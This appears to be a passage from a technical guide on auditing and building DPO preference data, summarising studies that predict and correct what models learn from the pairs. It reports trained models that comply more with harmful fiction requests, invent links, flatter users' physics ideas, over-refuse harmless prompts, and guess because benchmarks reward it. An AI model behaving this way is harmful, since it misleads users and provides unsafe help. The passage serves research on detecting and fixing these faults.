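An audit can help even when no particular fault is suspected. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored the pairs in several open DPO datasets for quality and built a smaller mixture from them. This mixture outperformed the larger individual datasets across a range of benchmarks.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Counts and probes both require a developer to know what to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find the differences between chosen and rejected responses without anyone having to name traits in advance. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's activations into more readable parts.

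For each token, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has a list of 4,096 activations at each layer. A single activation usually means little, because the model spreads each concept over many activations and uses each activation for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the original list from the few that are active. Because only a few can be active at once, many features come to correspond to something recognisable, such as bold type or the opening of a refusal. Another language model can read passages in which a feature is active and write a label for it.

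Movva and colleagues found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, they also detected the preference for toxic answers over refusals that EvalTree had found. They report that relabelling the harmful examples in that data improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the features predict what a model will learn. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, with about 65,000 features, 128 of them active per token. Single features can be too narrow. For example, one feature represented bold type in web text and another represented bold type in mathematical documents. So they grouped features that tend to occur together and treated each group as a concept. They used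 two methods to look for patterns in Dolci's 260,000 preference pairs.

The prompt-conditioned procedure starts from a kind of prompt and looks for what distinguishes the chosen responses there.

1. For every pair, measure how active each feature is in the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Subtract the rejected response's value from the chosen one's.
2. Group prompt features that occur on the same prompts, and group response features whose differences rise and fall together.
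3. For each group of prompt features, select the pairs whose prompts express it most strongly. Calculate the average difference in each response concept over these pairs, and subtract the average over all other pairs.
4. Rank the combinations of prompt group and response concept by the size of the result.

Comparing chosen and rejected responses separately for each type of prompt makes it possible to tell whether the pairs teach the desired behavior. If the chosen responses contain more refusals on dangerous requests, the pairs support the model's safeguards, but if they contain more refusals on ordinary requests for advice, training on them will encourage over-refusal. A count over the whole dataset would combine these two cases.

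The feature-conditioned procedure starts from a response concept and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it.

1. Describe each pair by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which side they are on, and sort the pairs into 512 clusters with similar content.
2. For each feature in a concept, score the pair +1 if the feature is present only in the chosen response, −1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over the concept's features.
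3. Subtract the average score outside a cluster from the average inside it.
4. Discard any result that changes sign between two halves of the data, and rank the rest.

In an invented example, the refusal concept averages −0.30 in a cluster of pairs about dark fiction and +0.02 elsewhere. The difference is −0.32, so the labels in that cluster penalise refusing. The first step ignores which response was chosen because clusters built from chosen-minus-rejected differences would already contain a preference, and the later test would only detect what the clustering had built in. Subtracting the outside average removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as chosen responses having more features of every kind because they are longer.

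To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses from the model before and after DPO and measured how much each concept had changed. The feature-conditioned predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-conditioned predictions accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58). The researchers attribute the gap to the small size of many prompt groups, which often make up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the figures may be lower for requests unlike those in the training data.

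### Problems in Dolci

The feature-conditioned procedure found many pairs in Dolci that reward compliance with harmful requests. Often the request is framed as fiction, the chosen response complies, and the rejected one refuses. In line with this, models refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests after DPO than before it. The same was true of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a different preference set. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the shift towards compliance was an improvement.

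The prompt-conditioned procedure found narrower problems. On sensitive topics, the preference data favored responses with links to outside resources, and the trained model produced many more links, almost all of them invented. On physics questions, especially speculative or nonsensical ones, the model learned to praise the user's ideas. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, describes another cluster of requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The data favored writing the scene over declining, a pattern few developers would think to test for.

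Scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed after DPO, and Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside the physics group. But finding few such pairs is only weak evidence that a dataset won't teach sycophancy, because Olmo 3 appears to have learned sycophantic agreement from a contrast between two models that isn't visible in any single pair.

### Changing what the model learns from the pairs

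Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait while keeping the rest of the preference data.

| Remedy | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Remove the pairs, or only the tokens, that contain the trait |
| Reward shaping | Correct the loss using a score for how strongly each response shows the trait |
| Steering | Shift the model's activations so that responses with the trait are already likely |
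| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction that asks for the trait, then remove it after training |

The last three rely on the same idea. If something else already accounts for the trait's presence in the chosen response, the model has less to learn from it. For reward shaping, this is easiest to see in a corrected DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · m + λ · Δs )

Here Δs is the trait score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If λ · Δs is 0.6, the pair has a gradient weight of 0.35 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, instead of the usual 0.50, as though the model had already learned part of the preference. If the rejected response scores higher by the same amount, the correction is −0.6 and the weight is 0.65. The model therefore learns less from pairs that reward the trait and more from pairs that penalise it. Reversing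 the sign of λ strengthens the trait.

The remedies worked well against excessive formatting. Token removal and reward shaping were best at bringing bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and dashes back towards their rates before DPO, generally with little loss of accuracy. But correcting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Corrections based on sparse autoencoder features were more specific but reduced the targeted formatting less.

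For harmful requests, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals without also increasing refusals of harmless requests, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering can at best keep the model from learning an unwanted behavior, whereas reward shaping with a larger λ can push the model beyond where it stood before DPO. However, when the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, its general abilities declined roughly in proportion to λ. Steering worked poorly on refusals when applied to the chosen responses and better when applied to the rejected ones. Inoculation prompts had no consistent benefit for refusals, although they had suppressed the traits that the researchers planted earlier.

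Results were much weaker for faults confined to one kind of prompt. For invented links, physics flattery, the strange fan fiction and the model's ability to recognise benchmark questions, the best remedy reduced the fault on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and the model still invented more links than it had before DPO. Physics flattery is hard to separate from ordinary politeness or from other answers about physics, and the dataset contains few examples that could teach the distinction.

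The fan fiction also shows a limit of comparing checkpoints, since a fault that grows during preference training can come from an earlier stage. Filtering out the matching preference pairs didn't stop DPO from increasing the behaviour, and the researchers then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that DPO amplified a tendency the model already had, perhaps through other pairs that reward related writing.

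Bhalla and colleagues did this work at Goodfire, which markets a tool called Silico that uses the method. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the results, though both the paper and the company's own account report the faults it couldn't fully correct.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

Once an audit has identified influential training examples, a developer can delete, reweight, or edit them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on the same examples. It used SFT data, where each example has one response, and its main target was abstention on questions with no reliable answer.

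They selected examples with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) is the loss on example z, and f measures the target behaviour, here the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 test questions. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how strongly that loss resists movement in each direction. The term −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ) estimates how the parameters would move if z had more weight, and multiplying by ∇f(θ) converts that movement into a change in abstention. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so Luo and colleagues used an approximation.

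From 64,000 ranked examples, they took the 1,600 predicted to increase abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to reduce it most. They then retrained four models with these examples deleted, given double weight, or rewritten. Rewriting kept the question and replaced the response with one of 80 abstaining statements. In one example, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response compared them confidently. Rewriting makes this a good example instead of only removing it, as deletion does.

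Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, no more reliable than those of changing random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Rewriting examples consistently increased abstention. Each cell in the table gives recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, followed by precision, the percentage of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

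| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to increase abstention, rewritten | Examples predicted to reduce abstention, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 35 / 66 | 39 / 66 | 43 / 63 | 49 / 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48 / 75 | 48 / 67 | 56 / 69 | 63 / 64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42 / 73 | 47 / 72 | 63 / 66 | 49 / 72 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 47 / 77 | 50 / 73 | 60 / 71 | 63 / 68 |

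The drop in precision means the models also abstained on more questions they should have answered. Still, the gains were largest on the two kinds of question used to select the examples, those with unknown answers and those with false premises, so the models had not simply learned to abstain everywhere. Rewriting more examples strengthened the effect, but deleting or upweighting more had no consistent effect. Ranking examples with the smallest model also worked for the other three, generally much better than random selection, which could reduce the compute the method needs for large models.

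The same approach was less precise for safety. Rewriting the examples predicted to increase refusals raised Olmo 2 7B's score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88. But its score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also found that deleting training examples did little to reduce most habits acquired in SFT, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Refusal was the main exception. Some habits appeared even when they trained a model only on coding examples, which suggests that SFT had brought out a general assistant style already present in the model. If so, these habits don't come from a small group of examples that could be deleted.

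Nobody has repeated Luo and colleagues' full comparison on preference data, but the Olmo 2 results are consistent with their findings: swapping the labels of the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful compliance more than removing the pairs did. Swapping is appropriate only when the rejected response is better. If both responses are poor, someone has to write or sample a new chosen response.

When an audit identifies faulty pairs, a developer should correct them and repeat preference training from the SFT model, because new pairs would otherwise have to counteract the faulty ones. If the audit finds no faulty pairs, or the fault was already present after SFT, new targeted pairs are worth trying as long as the model sometimes responds well.

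## Building pairs that differ only in the fault

A targeted pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, and any of them can introduce an unintended difference. The developer first chooses the prompts, then decides who writes each response, how to label the pair, and which pairs to discard.

### Choosing the prompts

The diagnosis set rarely contains enough failing prompts to train on. In the earlier example, 400 prompts produced only 14 faults on medication questions. The developer therefore collects or writes several hundred new prompts of the same kind. These should vary in topic, length and wording, so that the model doesn't learn to apply the correction only when a particular phrase appears.

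The new set must exclude held-out prompts and close paraphrases of them. For *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took their starting prompts from a benchmark's training portion, then searched the generated prompts for word sequences shared with the test prompts.

Some prompts yield more useful preference pairs than others. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score five responses to each prompt from 0 to 9. Pairs built on prompts whose scores were close together (a variance of 1.5 or less) gave better results than pairs built on prompts whose scores were far apart. He and colleagues suggest that close scores force a model to learn finer distinctions. They were improving general chat quality, but a prompt used to repair a specific fault must also produce that fault at least some of the time.

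### Four ways to write the responses

Suppose a model often ignores the order a user requests for a list. The pairs below are invented examples for the prompt "In one sentence, name three French rivers in alphabetical order."

| Construction | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the model | The Dordogne, the Loire and the Rhône are three French rivers. | Three French rivers are the Seine, the Loire and the Garonne. |
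| Correction of a bad response | Three French rivers are the Garonne, the Loire and the Seine. | Three French rivers are the Seine, the Loire and the Garonne. |
| Damage to a good response | The Dordogne, the Loire and the Rhône are three French rivers. | The Loire, the Dordogne and the Rhône are three French rivers. |
| Strong model against weak model | In alphabetical order, three major rivers of France are the **Garonne**, the **Loire** and the **Rhône**. | France has Seine, Danube and Loire. |

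In the corrected and damaged pairs, only the order differs. The two samples also differ in their rivers and sentence structure. The strong and weak models' responses also differ in length, grammar, bold type and accuracy (the Danube doesn't flow through France).

### Sampling the model twice

Two on-policy responses have the same author, and the model really does produce both of them. But the developer needs one response with the fault and one without. If a share p of responses is good, the probability that k samples include at least one of each kind is

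1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 20% of responses are good, two samples give a usable pair, with one good and one bad response, 32% of the time, and eight samples give one 83% of the time. If only 2% are good, these rates fall to 4% and 15%. PACE, a method from *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), addresses this shortage by combining two ways of building pairs. It draws two solutions to each maths problem and pairs them if exactly one is right. If both are wrong, it uses a corrected solution as the chosen response, and if both are right, it discards the problem.

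The unintended differences here are features that tend to accompany success, such as extra length, and a judge biased toward long answers will make the problem worse. Using one model to write both answers doesn't prevent this. Lee and colleagues drew all their maths pairs from one model's answers to the same 3,500 problems, and correctness still accounted for only part of what a model learned from the pairs.

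### Correcting the model's own response

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct and had GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, improve each one with as few changes as possible. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. In one example, Llama had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision changed the count from two to three.

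They compared this contrastive revision with three other ways of making pairs, using the same 32,000 prompts. Word overlap in the table is the share of distinct tokens the two responses have in common, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The last two columns show the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

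| Source of the pairs | Word overlap | Edit distance | Change with DPO | Change with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's response, revised by GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two samples from the model, with a judge | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Other models' responses, with a judge | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo response over the model's own | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

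APO-zero is an alternative to DPO with the loss σ(r⁻) − σ(r⁺), where r⁺ and r⁻ are β times the change in the log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. It separately pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, whereas DPO controls only the difference between r⁺ and r⁻.

The best evidence for revision is the comparison with new GPT-4 Turbo responses. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen side in both sets, but the new responses differed from the model's own in many more ways, and training on them lowered the score. Revision's advantage over pairing two sampled responses is less certain because it depends on the training method. With plain DPO, revised pairs did worse than sampled ones on this version of the benchmark and about the same on a later version (+5.05 against +5.20). Picking the best checkpoint by its benchmark score also inflates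 every figure.

Revision tends to add length and the reviser's own style. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, and it also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital to the restaurant answer. DPO on the revised pairs lengthened the model's responses by 966 characters, compared with 341 for the sampled pairs. A developer repairing one fault can give a narrower instruction, such as "put the items in the requested order and change nothing else".

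### Damaging a good response

The developer can also start with a response that lacks the fault and add it, which is useful when the fault is easier to add than to remove. But an artificial fault may be cruder than a real one, and if the model would hardly ever write such a response, making it less probable does little good. Also, if a language model edits every rejected response and none of the chosen ones, its phrasing can reveal which responses were rejected.

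*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used this construction in an unusually complete study that diagnosed biases and then corrected them. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for five biases in reward models and LLM judges: preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

They measured each bias with a double rewrite:

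1. GPT-4o writes an ordinary response to a query.
2. GPT-4o rewrites it to add the trait. For length, the instruction was to make the response longer but change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the result to take the trait out again.
4. The reward model compares the versions from steps 2 and 3.

Comparing the rewrite from step 2 with the original response would have confused the trait with the side effects of rewriting. The double rewrite instead compares two versions that have both been through the rewriter.

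Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 such pairs for each trait and took the majority of three human judgements on each pair. They then calculated skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the trait, and miscalibration, the share in which its preference differs from the human majority's. Both measures are needed because a model can prefer the trait as often as people do, but in different pairs. If people prefer the list in two pairs out of ten, and the model prefers it in two other pairs, both have a skew of 20%, but they disagree on four pairs.

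The four reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five traits. The LLM judges preferred the more agreeable version in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people did so in about half.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the training data for pairs in which neither response had the trait. GPT-4o then added the trait to the rejected response and left the chosen response unchanged. This counters the shortcut the models had learned, because the trait now appears only in the rejected response. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per trait, added 250 ordinary pairs to each of the sets for lists and jargon, and fine-tuned the reward models on the resulting data.

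| Trait | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. For lists and agreement, the reward models started with a skew equal to or below people's, so training against the trait moved them further from people's preferences. Measuring what people prefer before building the pairs would have shown that those two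 traits needed different pairs, or none.

These pairs also differed in more than the intended fault. The rejected response was already the worse one before GPT-4o damaged it, and GPT-4o rewrote only that response. A stricter set would use the double rewrite for both training and testing, with the version from step 3 as the chosen response.

The study repaired reward models but didn't use them to train a chat model, so it doesn't show that users would get less vague answers.

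### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

The large-and-small method, which produced nearly half of Dolci's preference pairs, takes the least work. It needs no editor or judge, because the larger model's response is always the chosen one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that this works because a model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, even if neither is better than what it can already write.

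They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3 SFT, on responses from Qwen models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, but that data relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of grading by GPT-4o. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged only 57.5, so imitating it can't explain the gain.

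In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues showed how a model can go beyond its training examples. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on responses with different numbers of bold section headings, then counted the headings in its new responses.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
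| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three headings over two learned to write more headings rather than exactly three, and it turned almost every word into a heading. An unintended difference that looks trivial in each pair can therefore have a large effect if it is in the same direction in every pair.

A wider gap in quality helps only up to a point. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The probabilities of both responses fell during those runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall did harm because even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own.

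Curci and colleagues explain why using only two models is risky. Suppose the larger model uses some formatting feature in a share p₁ of its responses and the smaller one in a share p₂, independently of each other. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the two responses, can identify the chosen one with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p₁ − p₂|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, a classifier that sees only whether a response has bullet points can tell which model wrote it with 70% accuracy, however many pairs the developer collects. The larger model might also use more bullet points than the smaller one on maths questions but fewer on requests for advice. These gaps may cancel in the overall average, but the model being trained can still learn a separate shortcut for each kind of prompt.

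Such shortcuts can be very strong. Curci and colleagues tried a formatting-only classifier on maths responses, a logistic regression on 11 features that included numbered lists and the marker before the final answer, but not length. Its AUROC was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for the other. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 50% is chance. At 100%, a model could learn to order every pair correctly without doing any maths.

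Using more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and drew the two responses from different tiers. The table gives the average change in benchmark score, in points.

| Trained model | One pair of models | Nine models, no judge | Original data, many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
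| Qwen 1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also matched the performance of the Olmo 2 preference data when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on pairs from two small Qwen models. The two studies used different generating models, trained models and training settings, so the method's success probably depends on the combination of these.

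Pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's is a poor way to repair a specific fault, because the responses differ in everything the two models do differently, which can include traits such as sycophancy. Keeping only the pairs where just the weak model's response shows the fault would help, but the other differences would remain.

### Near misses

A response can be wrong for one prompt and right for another. "Three French rivers are the Seine, the Loire and the Garonne" is wrong if the prompt asks for alphabetical order but right if it asks for north to south. If this response appears in training only as the rejected one, the model may learn to avoid it for every prompt instead of following the requested order.

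Wang and colleagues look for such near misses using a constraint pass ratio:

r = (number of the prompt's constraints that the response satisfies) / (number of constraints in the prompt)

The rivers prompt requires one sentence, three French rivers and alphabetical order. The response meets two of these three requirements, so its ratio r is 2/3. A response with a ratio of 1 needs no correction, and one with a ratio of 0 is too far off to be useful. Wang and colleagues concentrate on failures with a ratio of at least 0.5 and create up to two pairs from each.

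| Pair | Prompt asks for | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Alphabetical order | Garonne, Loire, Seine | Seine, Loire, Garonne |
| Reverse | Order from north to south | Seine, Loire, Garonne | Garonne, Loire, Seine |

For the forward pair, a stronger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) writes a hint about what went wrong, and the model being trained uses the hint to write the correction. Both responses therefore come from the same model, which avoids the main weakness of having a stronger model write the revision.

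For the reverse pair, Gemini writes a new prompt that the failed response answers correctly. This balancing pair teaches the opposite lesson on a similar prompt, so that the model learns when the correction doesn't apply. The failed response must be true, safe and complete, so a response with a factual error is never the chosen one. The new prompt must replace the constraint that the response violated with a different one, and must not reveal the response.

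Wang and colleagues sampled 6,000 responses from 2,000 prompts, and 2,428 of the responses were near misses. These produced 1,443 forward pairs but only 282 reverse pairs. In a separate audit of 200 held-out examples, at least two of the three human annotators agreed with the reverse label on 99% of them.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and tested it on 146 held-out near misses. After training on forward pairs alone, the model's margin under the new prompt favoured the right response in only 6.8% of cases. The margin measures change from the reference model, so training had usually pushed the model away from a response that was now correct. Adding the reverse pairs raised the figure to 62.3% without harming the ranking under the original prompts. Adding 282 duplicated forward pairs left it at 6.8%, and adding reverse prompts made by mechanically altering the broken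 constraint raised it to 32.9%. Even with the proper reverse pairs, the average margin under the new prompts was close to zero, so these pairs mostly offset the harm from the forward pairs and did not teach a strong preference.

Forward pairs alone also had side effects. The average response on an instruction-following benchmark grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, but only to 2,565 when the data included reverse pairs. On the third turn of multilingual conversations, the score fell from 69.5 to 66.1 with forward pairs alone but rose to 70.5 with both kinds. But too many reverse pairs can weaken the correction. The benchmark score was 34.4 with forward pairs alone, 35.5 with about 20 reverse pairs per 100 forward ones, and 32.8 with 30.

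### Deciding the label

The label should record which response has the fault. Votes for the better response overall often don't show this, even when the voters are experts. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected votes from more than 736 clinicians on pairs of medical answers. The clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, so the researchers could compare each vote with the same person's scores.

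In about 5,200 comparisons with complete data, the preferred answer scored no higher than the other on a given safety criterion 39% to 46% of the time. Most of these were ties, and the preferred answer scored lower in only 2% to 4% of comparisons. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. Clarity and completeness matter in medical advice, so the clinicians may have judged well, but their votes reflected more than which response was safer.

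If a developer used 1,000 of these votes as pairs for teaching harmlessness, the chosen answer would be less harmful in about 540 pairs, equally harmful in 420, and more harmful in 40, based on the study's figures. To produce a safer ranking of models, Elhassan and colleagues reversed any vote that conflicted with the clinician's own scores for harmlessness or accuracy. For training pairs, the developer should also discard the 420 ties, which can teach only unintended differences.

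A grader can check for the fault by answering one question about each response separately, such as "Are the rivers in the order the user asked for?" He et al. found some support for scoring responses one at a time. When a language model scored single responses with a simple prompt, the trained model averaged 43.5 over five benchmarks. Comparing two responses at once gave 41.5, and adding detailed guidelines and explanations lowered this to 40.3. The language model was judging overall quality, though, where guidelines may leave out something important, while a question about one fault is meant to leave out everything else.

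### Filtering the pairs

Once both responses have grades, the developer keeps a pair only if the rejected response has the fault and the chosen one doesn't. The two responses should match on every other fault in the list. If the rejected rivers response also names the Danube, the model learns about geography as well as order from the pair.

It also helps if the rejected response is good in other ways. In separate tests on general chat data, He and colleagues got the best results from pairs in which both responses scored about 8 or higher on a 0-to-9 scale, from pairs with a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points, and from mixing the model's own responses with other models'. Because the data was general chat, the exact thresholds may not suit a repair. A developer can also filter by length, although that is harder when the fault is padding.

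### Checking what predicts the label

Before training, the developer should test whether length, formatting or authorship alone can predict which response is the chosen one. The accuracy formula that Curci and colleagues use works for any single feature f:

accuracy = P( f(chosen) > f(rejected) ) + ½ · P( f(chosen) = f(rejected) )

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 640 of 1,000 pairs, shorter in 320 and the same length in 40. Picking the longer response, and guessing at random when the lengths are equal, then predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.64 + 0.02, or 66%. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone would usually give between 47% and 53%, so this set favours longer responses. An accuracy well below 50% is just as bad, because the model can learn to write shorter responses. The developer should repeat the calculation for each type of prompt, since a bias towards longer responses in one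 type can cancel a bias towards shorter ones in another.

Several weak clues can also add up to a strong one. A logistic regression on all the features together will detect this if the developer tests it on held-out pairs and keeps both responses to a prompt in the same split. For authorship, a count is enough if the developer has recorded who wrote or edited each response. When GPT-4 Turbo revises every chosen response and no rejected one, authorship predicts the label perfectly.

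If a feature predicts the label, the developer can rewrite the responses, remove some pairs, or add pairs in which the feature goes with the opposite label. The same editor can rewrite both responses, or the model in training can write its own corrections from hints, so that authorship doesn't predict the label. Sometimes the feature is part of the fault, as when removing padding makes every chosen response shorter, and the set then needs other pairs in which the longer response is better. Even when no measured feature predicts the label, the responses can still differ in ways the developer didn't measure, including traits that the generating models pass on, such as sycophancy.

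## Confident hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unfounded as though it were true. The statement usually sounds plausible, so readers who don't already know the answer have little reason to question it. Preference pairs can correct this by favouring the right answer over a wrong one, if the model sometimes gets the fact right. If it never does, the pairs can favour abstention, a response in which the model says it doesn't know.

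### Sorting the failures

"Hallucination" covers several faults that need different preference pairs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues' distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions in the prompt. A finer division is useful for building pairs.

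| Fault | How to detect it | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Compare the answer with a reference | The right fact, or an abstention |
| Invented source | Look up the title, author or link | The same answer without the source, or with a real one |
| Claim that a supplied document doesn't support | Check each claim against the document | An answer limited to what the document contains |
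| Invented tool use | Compare the calls with the list of available tools | An admission that the necessary tool is missing |

Checking whether claims are true doesn't catch every hallucination. A true claim can come with an invented reference, and a summary can include a true fact that isn't in the source document. The invented links in models trained on Dolci show that a hallucination can come from earlier preference data. When it does, the developer should correct that data first.

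When a model gets facts wrong, the developer samples each question about ten times at the model's usual settings and grades every answer against a reference. The boundaries between the groups below are a matter of judgement.

| Right answers in ten samples | Likely situation | Pairs to build |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | The model knows the fact | Right answer over abstention |
| 1 to 7 | The model has some knowledge but often errs | Right answer over wrong answer |
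| 0 | The model probably lacks the fact | Abstention over wrong answer |

The reference is necessary because samples can agree on a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Scattered answers like these suggest guessing. But when they asked the model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the word has one. Terven and colleagues note that consistent errors can escape methods that look for disagreement between samples.

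Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time will produce no right answers in ten samples 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Before concluding that the model lacks a fact, the developer should sample the questions that scored zero again, up to the 100 samples suggested earlier.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination partly to pretraining and partly to the way developers grade models afterwards. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. They show that a base model that fits its training data well should hallucinate on such facts at a rate at least equal to the share of them that appear only once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They prove this by showing that producing valid statements is at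 least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, which a model can't do reliably for a date it has hardly seen.

Later training could teach the model to admit doubt, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who use these scores to choose models and training methods end up favouring models that guess.

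Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing benchmarks. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer would still earn 1 and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated confidence. The table gives expected scores for three questions, using the share of right answers in ten samples as p.

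| Right answers in ten | No penalty | t = 0.3 (penalty 0.43) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.43 | −1.00 | −3.00 |

The model should answer the first question under all four rules. The second is worth answering, and so counts as "known", only if a wrong answer does little harm. A developer of a medical assistant might choose a threshold of 0.9 or higher, while a developer of a quiz game might not need one.

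The same incentive can enter preference data. If a grader counts every abstention as a failed answer, or prefers a confident tone, the resulting pairs will train the model to guess.

### Preferring the accurate answer

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so it can't be graded as simply right or wrong the way a short answer can. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2026) built preference pairs for long answers by measuring factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. It used VeriScore, in which language models split an answer into claims and check each one against web search results.

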